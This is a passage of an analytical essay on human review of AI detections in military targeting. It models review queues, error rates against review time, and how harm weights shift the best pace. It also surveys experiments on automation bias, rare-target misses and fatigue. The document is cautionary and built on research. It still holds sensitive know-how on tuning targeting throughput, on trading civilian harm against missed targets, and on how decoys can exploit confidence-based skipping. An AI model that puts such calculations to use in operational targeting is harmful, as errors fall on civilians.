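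It also matters whether the newer detection shows the same object. *WiFresh* (2020) examines data packets that update a receiver about a single source. When a single server takes the oldest first, the receiver's information is freshest on average at a load of about 53% of capacity. Sending more updates beyond that makes the information staler, because each one joins the back of a longer line. With newest-first, more updates always help, and dropping the old ones does not make the information staler. In a calculation for five servers in *Optimizing Data Freshness, Throughput, and Delay in Multi-Server Information-Update Systems* (2016), oldest-first service with an unlimited queue makes information ever staler as the load nears capacity, while a queue with only ten places keeps the staleness within bounds.

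This is a good argument for looking at only the latest of ten detections of one convoy and deleting the rest, but it doesn't apply to detections of ten different convoys, because each deletion may mean missing a target.

Discarding expired tasks also requires knowing which ones have expired. Gaver and Jacobs assume that the server knows how long tasks of a given type tend to last but not how long any particular one will. In one of their models, the server cannot recognise expired tasks and works on them anyway. They call this pessimistic but not necessarily unrealistic, because the server may lack the capabilities needed to monitor waiting tasks. A reviewer can work out a picture's age from its time stamp, but someone has to look again to find out whether a lorry in the picture is still there.

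### Missed targets and strikes on old information

A late review can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a missile launcher drives off while its detection is in the queue. If the reviewer sees that the picture is old and discards it, or a later check finds an empty field, the force has missed a target and wasted some work. If neither happens, the reviewer may correctly identify the launcher in the picture but pass on a location it has already left.

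A lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can be 275 metres from its detected position after 33 seconds, more than two kilometres away after four and a half minutes and 60 kilometres away after two hours. The area it could be in grows with the square of the delay, from about a quarter of a square kilometre after 33 seconds to about 16 square kilometres after four and a half minutes. Finding it again takes sensor time and may create new detections, which join the queue.

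Information about a building can also go out of date, because the building's use can change. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed scores of children. The United States had once classified the building as part of a naval facility. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information who did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

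No published account of the Minab school strike blames a review queue. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" when told to re-verify old intelligence. The case is still relevant to queues because re-verifying each old entry adds to analysts' workload, which gives a busy staff a reason to skip it. Time in the queue is also only part of the information's age, since it may be hours or years old when it joins and continues to age after the reviewer accepts it.

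### The queue moves to the next desk

Faster image review sends more work to the people who develop, check and approve targets. In the invented example, 78 percent of the detections are correct, so a team that judges 600 an hour without mistakes accepts about 470. If one in ten of those becomes a nomination, the staff who handle target development, legal review and approval receive 47 nominations an hour. If they can finish 50 an hour, they are busy, with a load of 0.94, but they keep up.

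Now suppose a better display halves the image review time with no loss of accuracy. The reviewers can judge all 900 detections an hour, so their queue disappears. They accept 700 and pass on 70 nominations an hour to staff who can still finish only 50. After an eight-hour shift, 160 nominations are waiting, and the newest will wait more than three hours. Image review has risen from 600 detections an hour to 900, while finished targets have risen from 47 an hour to 50.

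Bartolucci and Vivo expect a similar effect in offices, where AI "could relieve one layer while overloading another", but they leave modeling junior and senior reviewers separately to future work. In targeting, the later stages of review were already under strain in 2018, when the Joint Chiefs advised against vetting every target.

Keeping a nomination waiting also takes more resources than keeping a detection waiting, because somebody has to keep the object in view. The Army's goal is 1,500 targets a day, each of which the force must track continuously from detection to strike, according to Army Times. By Little's law, if each target spends two hours between detection and strike, the force must track 125 at any moment (1,500 × 2/24). If delays at the later review stages stretch this to six hours, it must track 375. Sensors watching targets that await review by a lawyer or a commander can't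 search for new ones.

A lawyer or target developer who doubts an identification may send it back to the image analysts, which adds to their work. At 588 new detections an hour, the analysts reach a load of 1 if just 2 percent of everything they judge is sent back.

### Assumptions that fail in war

Of Erlang C's assumptions, war most obviously breaks the one that items arrive independently of one another. An armoured division that starts to move produces hundreds of related detections. An enemy can also choose when to add to the load. If decoys add 60 detections an hour to the 540 a team already receives, they use up all its spare capacity, even if the reviewers recognise every decoy.

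Review times also vary, and they tend to rise when arrivals are highest. Bartolucci and Vivo observe that busy periods in many workplaces also bring harder cases. An offensive might bring smoke, damaged vehicles and civilians on the same roads as soldiers. If the average review went from two minutes to three, the team's capacity would fall to 400 an hour, and 540 arrivals would be a load of 1.35. The number of reviewers can also fall suddenly when a headquarters has to move or loses its data link.

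The basic formula also assumes that all items are alike, all servers are alike, and nothing leaves the queue before service, as *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) notes in a review of call-centre research. Real reviewers differ in skill, and detections differ in difficulty and in how quickly they expire.

The exact waits in the example are therefore not forecasts for any real command. At loads below 1 they are probably too short, since bursts of arrivals and uneven review times both lengthen queues. The capacity limit is much more reliable, because a team that can judge 600 items an hour cannot judge 900, however irregularly they arrive. The remaining items must wait or lapse.

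Reviewers can exceed that limit only by changing how they work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, describes overload as an "invisible collapse of review quality". If the 20 reviewers responded to 900 detections an hour by cutting each review from two minutes to 70 seconds, their load would fall below 90 percent of capacity and the backlog would soon clear.

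## How long to look at each detection

Shorter reviews would clear the backlog, but they lead reviewers to accept more false detections. Comparing the two effects requires knowing how the chance of a mistake changes with the length of a review.

### The error curve

In their model of people checking AI output, Bartolucci and Vivo use this one:

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*)

For targeting, the symbols can have these meanings:

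- *r* is the time a reviewer spends on one detection.
- *p*(*r*) is the chance that the reviewer accepts a false detection after looking for that long.
- *p*₀ is the same chance with no review at all.
- *p*∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, because some false detections look right in the picture.
- *κ* (kappa) is the reviewer's skill, meaning how quickly the catchable mistakes disappear.

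To finish the invented example, let *p*₀ = 1, *p*∞ = 0.05 and *κ* = 1/40 per second. A false detection that nobody looks at always gets through. Every 28 seconds of looking halves the remaining catchable mistakes, but 5 percent of false detections get through however long reviewers look. Suppose reviewers never reject a real target. At the higher threshold, the software sends the 20 reviewers 898 detections an hour, of which 700 are real and 198 are false.

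| Per hour (invented figures) | 120 seconds each | 80 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Detections reviewed | 600 | 898 |
| Chance of accepting a false detection | 9.7% | 17.9% |
| Real targets accepted | 467 | 700 |
| False detections accepted | 13 | 35 |

When the team spends 80 seconds on each detection instead of 120, it accepts 50% more real targets. It also accepts nearly three times as many false detections, because it reviews more of them and catches a smaller share. It gains about ten real targets for each extra mistake. A commander who thinks one wrongful acceptance is worse than ten missed targets should prefer 120 seconds.

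An 80-second review also leaves the team almost no spare capacity. The Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about half an hour per detection. Cutting the review to 75 seconds would reduce the wait to about 40 seconds but would add three false acceptances an hour.

The curve's shape has some experimental support. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) describes a US Army model in which a soldier's chance of having found a target rises quickly at first and then levels off, often below 100 percent however long the soldier looks. Clutter and distance slow the rise and lower the final level. Tests of trained Army personnel searching rural scenes for military targets roughly fit this pattern. Finding a hidden tank is a different task from judging a box that software has already drawn, so these tests support the general shape but not the invented figure of 40 seconds.

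If haze or clutter halved the reviewers' skill, the 35 false acceptances at 80 seconds would become 79. People also differ in how fast they search. In one of the Army experiments, the fastest of the 42 observers searched 75 to 85 percent faster than the average, depending on the type of image.

The assumption that reviewers never reject a real target favours short reviews. If reviewers who spent 80 seconds on each detection wrongly rejected one real target in ten, they would accept 630 real targets an hour instead of 700, which is still well above 467.

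### When to stop looking

A reviewer should stop when another second on a detection would prevent less expected harm than it costs the items waiting. To put this in symbols, let *π* be the chance that the detection is false, *K* the harm done by accepting a false one, and *θ* the cost of a second of the reviewer's time. The reviewer should keep looking as long as

*κKπ*(*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*) > *θ*

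The left side is the harm that the next second prevents, and it shrinks as the review goes on. The best review time is therefore

*r*\* = (1/*κ*) ln[*κKπ*(*p*₀ − *p*∞)/*θ*]

or zero if that comes out negative.

When a team is overloaded, time spent on one detection is taken from others that may lapse, so *θ* is the value of a second spent on another detection. If a wrongful acceptance is as bad as missing ten real targets, the best review time in the example is 94 seconds. At that point, one more second on the same detection prevents harm equivalent to missing about 0.005 real targets, and a second on the next detection gains the same amount.

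Because review time depends on the logarithm of the harm, large differences in harm lead to modest differences in time. If a mistake in a town is a hundred times worse than a mistake in open desert, a detection in the town should get about three more minutes of review, assuming each second of review is equally valuable in both cases. Reviewers have time to do this for a few detections an hour but not for hundreds.

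Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the same rule from a law of visual search that Koopman published in 1946. Lijo also finds that if workers know how often the AI errs and check accordingly, the share of errors that gets past them stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. A better detector would therefore save reviewers' time without reducing wrongful acceptances. With the example's value of *κ*, a detector whose detections were false a tenth as often would let reviewers spend 92 seconds less on each detection.

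It is dangerous for reviewers to believe that a detector has improved when it hasn't. In Lijo's model, people who think the error rate is a tenth of its true value check faster and let through ten times as many errors. The total loss is nearly five times that from overestimating the error rate tenfold, so reviewers who are unsure should assume a higher error rate. This matters for targeting because detectors get worse on unfamiliar ground. If the share of false detections doubled without reviewers noticing, they would spend 28 seconds too little on each detection.

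Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none before. This supports the idea that over-trust makes checking faster and worse, but the test involved no people. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change.

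The same trade-off appears in medicine, where one more test for a patient delays everyone behind them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) works out how a diagnostic service should manage it, and *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports biases in how people handled it in a laboratory. In a simulated surveillance task described in *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017), software that told operators when to move on made them 1.5 times as efficient at finding and classifying targets. Somebody still has to give such software the values of *K* and *θ* it applies.

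### The office model

Bartolucci and Vivo use the curve in a model of an office where staff either do a task by hand or check an AI draft of it. Most drafts need only the check. If an error escapes, the task comes back later and the same staff have to repair it. The average wait before someone starts on a task is

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *R*)/2 × *m*

where *m* is the average staff time per task, including repairs, *ρ* is the load, and *R* again measures how uneven the task times are. The formula treats the office as a single server with random arrivals.

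In one example, AI cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 51 but makes task times vary much more. Manual tasks vary little (*R* = 0.10). An AI draft takes 30 minutes to check, but 15 percent of drafts come back for repairs that take another two hours and twenty minutes on average, which raises *R* to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. The office was already often idle at that load, so saving time on ordinary tasks barely shortens the queue, while a task that arrives behind a long repair may wait for hours.

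The time saved matters more in a busier office. At 0.9 tasks an hour, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to about three. The two systems are equal at 0.76 tasks an hour.

The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Each second of checking delays every task behind it, so *θ* rises with the load. A higher *θ* shortens every review and raises the risk below which a draft gets no review. In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common while tasks keep arriving at the same rate. The extra checking and repairs congest the office, and the chance of error below which reviewers skip a draft rises from 11 percent to 33 percent.

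The reviewers in the model do the best they can, given how much delays and errors matter, so the result does not depend on tiredness or complacency. Training them to be more careful would change the result only if it also changed how much delays or errors matter, or made them quicker at finding errors.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive two conditions for AI to relieve a team that cannot keep up by hand. The first is that the AI route must take less human time in total:

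*r* + *p*(*r*) × average repair time < manual time

The second is that enough of the work must go through the AI. With *λ* tasks arriving per hour, one person's worth of capacity, and average times of *H* hours by hand and *m* hours with AI, the required share is

*x* > (*λH* − 1) / (*λ*(*H* − *m*))

At 1.1 tasks an hour, the office in the example would need to send 61 percent of its tasks through the AI. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even sending every task through the AI would not be enough, because each one would still take 51 minutes of human time.

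Both conditions take the number of tasks as given, which is hard to justify for targeting. Detection software creates much of the reviewers' work by finding objects in footage that nobody used to watch. A team could therefore spend far less time on each object than it did by hand and still fall further behind. Bartolucci and Vivo leave for future work the case where task arrivals depend on the system itself.

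### When a mistake cannot be reworked

In the office model, a missed error returns to the review queue as more work. That doesn't apply to a mistaken strike, which nobody can undo and which mostly harms people other than the analyst.

In the model, this means that the average repair time in the reviewers' queue is zero and the total time per detection is just *r*. Every cut in review time then looks like an improvement, because waits get shorter and more detections get through, while the queue's statistics don't measure the harm. Bartolucci and Vivo warn of the same problem in offices, where AI looks "artificially cheap" if customers or auditors have to deal with the errors. Lijo likewise notes that the person who misses an error often isn't the one who bears the consequences.

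Even a count of the mistakes that reviewers catch can mislead. In the example, the team rejects 119 false detections an hour when it spends 120 seconds on each detection, and 163 when it spends 80. It looks more vigilant at the faster pace but lets through nearly three times as many false detections. *Flow-by-Flow* argues more generally that undetected errors grow with the volume of output, while institutions respond only to the errors they see.

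After a strike, the force may never find out that it made a mistake. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, cites research on American operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, damage assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties that ground investigators later found. The miss rate for all strikes could be different, because these were cases that ground teams investigated. Air campaigns with few troops on the ground offer little chance to correct such errors.

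The RAND study also compares counts of civilian deaths in American operations in Syria in 2019. The US military counted 21, while outside organisations' estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. The gap shows that a review team can learn little about its mistakes from the official count, but it does not measure the military's error, because the methods differ and the outside groups could not see most military records. Buildings are especially hard to assess. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, explained in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that the attacker doesn't know who is inside before the strike or what effect the strike had.

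These objections undermine the waiting-time formula and the two conditions for relief more than they do the stopping rule. The rule's *K* can stand for any kind of harm, and Bartolucci and Vivo already include harm to customers and legal exposure in it. But an office can estimate part of *K* from its record of repair hours. A targeting team has no such record, so somebody has to choose the value.

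### How a heavier weight changes the best time

In the example, each real target accepted counts as 1 and each false detection accepted counts as −*K*. The best review time is the one that gives the highest total per hour.

| Weight of one wrongful acceptance, in real targets (invented figures) | Best review time | Detections reviewed per hour | Real targets accepted | False detections accepted |
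|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 80 seconds | 898 | 700 | 35 |
| 10 | 94 seconds | 766 | 597 | 24 |
| 20 | 141 seconds | 511 | 398 | 9 |
| 50 | 229 seconds | 314 | 245 | 4 |
| More than 71 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 20, the team does best by leaving 387 detections an hour unreviewed, about 300 of them real. If the team spread the same time over every detection, each would get 80 seconds, and the harm from 35 false acceptances would slightly outweigh the value of all 700 real targets.

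Above a weight of 71, no review time gives a positive total. Even with unlimited time to look at the same picture, analysts still approve 5 percent of the 198 false detections, or about ten mistakes for every 700 real targets. To reduce that number, the team needs evidence from another kind of source. If none is available, it should leave the objects alone.

The limit depends heavily on precision. In general, looking longer at the picture cannot justify accepting a detection once

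*K* > (1 − *π*) / (*π* × *p*∞)

At the lower threshold, where only 31 percent of detections are correct, the limit falls from 71 to 9. In the town from the earlier example, where 4 percent are correct, it is below 1. Out of 100 detections there, about four are real, and analysts would still accept almost five of the false ones however long they looked, so most of the detections they accepted would be wrong.

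Leaving detections unreviewed is safe for civilians only if those detections are not struck. But in the office model, drafts that seem low-risk pass without a check. Applied to targeting, that rule would send detections with high confidence scores straight to nomination, and would let more of them through as the queue grew. An enemy could exploit this with a good decoy. Bartolucci and Vivo recognise this weakness in work such as fraud detection, where opponents can learn which cases get little scrutiny, and suggest making some of the checks random.

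Dropping some detections entirely can also make sense even if mistakes carry no special weight. A reviewer may need time to load a picture and get oriented before learning anything. Accuracy then follows an S-shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, instead of rising fastest in the first second as the curve assumes. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* proves that with an S-shaped curve, the best plan for a fixed amount of time can be to skip some tasks and divide the time equally among the rest.

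Suppose a reviewer has two minutes for three pictures, and the chance of judging a picture correctly is 20 percent after 40 seconds, 70 percent after 60 and 95 percent after 120. Splitting the time equally among all three gives 0.6 correct judgements on average, splitting it between two gives 1.4, and spending it all on one gives 0.95. The reviewer should look at two and skip the third.

Whether to skip a detection depends on what it is and where it is. The same risk of error is easier to justify for a missile launcher than for a supply lorry. A lorry among houses has little value as a target, and striking it in error could do serious harm, so it is a good candidate to leave unreviewed and unstruck. A single review time for the whole queue would give that lorry as much attention as the launcher.

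The weights in the table apply to accepting a detection, which is still several steps from a strike. Suppose a wrongful strike counts as much as 500 real targets. If later checks stopped 49 of every 50 false acceptances and let every real target through, the weight at image review would be 10. This depends on how reliable the later checks are. If image reviewers hurry because lawyers and target developers will look again, and those staff hurry because image reviewers have already looked, the weight is too low at both stages.

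Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016), in *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?*, show how much can depend on the weights given to mistakes and delay. In their model, a searcher receives unreliable tips about where a target is hiding and must decide whether to strike or wait for more. The model penalizes both striking the wrong place and waiting too long. With two possible hiding places, tips barely better than guesses, and a penalty for delay at least as large as the penalty for a mistake, the best policy is to strike at once, even though the searcher will be right only about half the time.

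A review team's pace implies a weight for wrongful acceptances relative to missed targets, even if the team never chose one. If the 20 reviewers in the example settled on 80 seconds per detection because that pace kept the queue moving, their choice would make sense only if a wrongful acceptance were no worse than missing about eight real targets.

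## How reviewers perform when hurried or overloaded

The ratio of about eight missed targets to one wrongful acceptance came from an invented error curve. To measure the real curve, researchers would have to give trained targeting staff a queue of detections with known answers and vary the workload. No public study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead tested radiologists, airport screeners, students, military cadets and members of the public on tasks that partly resemble wartime image review.

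### Reading at double speed

In 2015 the radiologist Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues measured the normal reporting speed of five hospital radiologists. Each then reported 12 abdominal CT scans at that speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice the speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases (10 percent) to 16 in 60 (27 percent), and four of the five radiologists did worse when hurried. In an interview about this pilot study, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study covering several hospitals.

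By coincidence, the invented curve gives almost the same result, with errors rising from 10 to 26 percent when review time falls from 120 seconds to 60. But the radiologists' errors were overlooked disease, while the curve describes reviewers who accept false detections.

Later evidence is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a retrospective study that compared reports with known errors to control reports. The 27 CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average and the controls took 25.0, and the 30 X-ray reports also showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence that speed is harmless, because hard cases take longer and also cause more errors, which could hide any benefit of taking more time. The 2015 experiment avoided that problem by assigning the speeds.

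Estimates of the size of the effect also differ widely. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the examination rate raises errors of omission by 25 percent, whereas major misses in the 2015 experiment rose by more than 160 percent. Two radiologists who reviewed the research, Muroff and Berlin, warned against generalising from studies with few radiologists and few scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

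These studies used trained professionals and real images, which makes them more relevant than most. But a radiologist spends many minutes searching a whole scan, while a targeting reviewer may spend only one or two judging a single box. Halving such a short review could reduce accuracy more, or less if most boxes are easy to judge.

### Rare targets

Radiologists and airport screeners also spend most of their time looking for things that aren't there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for targets. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when only 10 percent of images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence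 visual search performance*.

Searchers miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies covered in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Some misses may also be slips, made when people who are used to pressing the "absent" key press it too soon.

Training does not remove the effect. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the later session. The images were identical, so their difficulty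 cannot explain the gap, but the later session may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully people read during a test.

Searchers also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. In an airport-security game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If targeting reviewers behave the same way, they are most likely to overlook the rarest objects, which may include the most valuable ones. For example, a reviewer who sees hundreds of lorries for every missile launcher may become good at recognising lorries but dismiss the launcher.

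Detection software makes the reviewer's task easier than these searches by drawing a box around the place to look. Targets also make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees, because the software filters out most of the empty ground. But in the invented town, only 4 percent of detections are correct, which is still within the 2 to 5 percent range that most rare-target experiments cover.

### Following the machine's advice

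The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

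Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People changed their answers more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. Some changes may have been right, because the advice was sometimes correct and participants had averaged only 53 percent during practice, barely better than chance.

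In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

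Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and their totals are about what we would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and saw the AI agree would count as having rejected its advice.

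*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which it had been. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, which was random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

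| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants' first answers in the second experiment were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and deferring to it pushed their accuracy below chance. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Making it less like a person changed little, since participants still reversed 65 percent of the answers that a plain machine disagreed with in a text box. When the robot agreed, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information.

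Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model military image classification. Participants in that task relied on fading memories and could not check the answer. The cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide and rarely followed bad advice. This suggests that people defer most when they cannot check for themselves, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. A reviewer with a sharp picture of a tank is in a similar position to the cadets, while one with a few blurred pixels is closer to Holbrook's participants.

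In both designs, people also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. A reviewer who opens a picture with the box already drawn has no earlier answer of their own to stick to, so these experiments may understate how much the machine's label influences reviewers.

The timing of the advice may matter too. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports that people working with an instant AI cue averaged 87 percent accuracy when the cue was right, but 50 percent when it was false and the workload was high. In simulated groups of eight, accuracy was 99 percent with correct cues and 74 percent with false ones. Adding reviewers helps less when the same false cue has misled them all. A classifier that used people's brain signals from only their fast reactions, such as those within 0.8 seconds, still reached 70 percent accuracy on the false cues. The paper interprets this as a sign that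 people had begun to perceive the right answer before they accepted the wrong one.

Real accidents have involved both too much trust in automated systems and too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Errors in the system's automated identification contributed, as did an established practice of leaving it on automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Neither always trusting the machine nor always overruling it would have prevented both kinds of accident.

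Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But they tested cadets on ten aircraft each, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no queue and no consequences. Their design also could not test whether people overlook objects that the software fails to mark.

### Long watches

Reviewers who judge detections may work shifts as long as those of the analysts who watched drone video before Maven. Classic vigilance research, which tests sustained attention in the laboratory, is only a rough guide to how well they will perform. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in vigilance studies watch for brief signals, whereas a medical screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. Live drone video resembles the laboratory task because a figure may cross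 the screen and vanish, but reviewing a queue of still satellite images is more like medical screening.

Hospital studies have had mixed results on whether tiredness increases errors. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* examined 1,006 X-rays and found no significant difference in error rates between morning, evening and night shifts. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites other studies that found more errors at night, especially after midnight.

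Comparing day and night shifts is a poor test of fatigue because the night staff may be rested and may see different patients. A better test would track the same reviewers hour by hour as they assess equally difficult images. It would also need to separate tiredness from workload, since an attack may increase the workload during a reviewer's tenth hour.

### Learning to dismiss and learning to approve

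People say no too often when targets are rare, and can say yes too often when the software is reliable. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these tendencies from skill. It assumes that each picture gives the reviewer an impression that a target is present, and that this impression is stronger on average for real targets. Skill, written *d*′, is the difference between the average strengths of the impressions from real and false detections, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the reviewer's cut-off for saying yes lies from the midpoint between those averages, and is positive when the reviewer leans towards no.

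*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on rare targets. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer no, but there was no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals shifted towards no about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

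A hypothetical calculation shows how such a shift could affect the two streams of detections from the earlier example. The reviewers' skill stays constant (*d*′ = 2), and they have enough time to judge every detection.

| Share of detections that are correct (invented figures) | Reviewers' leaning | Real objects accepted per hour | Real objects dismissed | False detections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
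| 31% | none (*c* = 0) | 757 | 143 | 314 |
| 31% | towards no (*c* = 0.5) | 622 | 278 | 132 |
| 78% | none (*c* = 0) | 589 | 111 | 31 |
| 78% | towards yes (*c* = −0.5) | 653 | 47 | 61 |

The mostly correct stream still leads to fewer wrongful acceptances in total, because it contains far fewer false detections. But each false detection in it has a 31 percent chance of being accepted if reviewers lean towards yes, compared with 7 percent in the mostly false stream if they lean towards no.

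These leanings need not come from carelessness. If *K* is again the harm of a wrongful acceptance, measured in missed real targets, the criterion with the best expected result is

*c*\* = ln(*K* × false detections / real detections) / *d*′

When *K* is 1, the best criterion is 0.39 for the mostly false stream and −0.63 for the mostly correct one, so adapting to each stream minimises reviewers' total mistakes. When *K* is 10, the best criterion for the mostly correct stream rises to 0.52. Reviewers should then lean towards no even though most of what they see is real, which is the opposite of what they have learned from the stream.

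The evidence that reliable software gets reviewers into the habit of approving its output comes mainly from other fields. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may be more likely to check when they occasionally see an obvious mistake.

Whether seeing mostly false detections teaches reviewers to dismiss them is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted much further towards answering "no" when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without such feedback, the effect reversed, and people included more doubtful cases in a category as it became rarer. Judging a box resembles sorting more than searching, and targeting reviewers often never learn whether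 they were right. They might therefore start accepting doubtful lorries as launchers when real launchers become scarce. But many false detections, such as boulders, are obvious on sight, so the pictures themselves give reviewers a kind of feedback.

Reviewers can also carry habits from one set of conditions into another. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Wolfe's group in which a short run of searches with common targets and feedback made people readier to say yes in the rare-target searches that followed. The same might happen to a team that spends the morning on a depot where 83 percent of detections are correct and then switches to a town where 4 percent are. In the town, the team would accept about 30 of the 96 false detections in every 100 if it had the leaning towards yes from the table, compared with about six if it had the leaning towards no.

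Hurry could strengthen whichever habit a reviewer already has, because it leaves less time to consider contrary evidence, but this is a guess. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of time limits on the shift, and the experiments with time limits often differed from those without them in other ways.

### When AI help improves both speed and accuracy

AI advice often helps. In a virtual-reality drone task described in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), correct AI cues substantially improved the accuracy of groups under high workload, with groups of two reaching 92 percent and groups of eight 99 percent. These results cover only correct cues, so they don't measure the harm from bad advice.

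The surveillance software that signalled when operators should move on is a better example of improving both speed and results. It managed the operators' time but left them to judge each object. In a breast-screening trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work, and they detected more cancers.

Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer on AI advice. About half of the changes were improvements among those with the least background in AI, no better than chance, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. To be helpful, software therefore needs either users who can tell good advice from bad or enough reliability that they rarely have to.

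Some software is reliable enough at a narrow task to run without human correction. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make crashes more likely. A launch is the same manoeuvre each time, so engineers can test the software on it thoroughly. Detectors work in changing conditions against an enemy who tries to fool them, so good test results are weaker evidence that they will be reliable in use.

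It may also help to show the AI's advice after people have made their own judgement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They tended to count these events more accurately when they used the AI afterwards as a quality check than when they worked alone, especially if its suggestions came with explanations. The study was too small to rule out chance, and a second look takes time that an overloaded team may not have.

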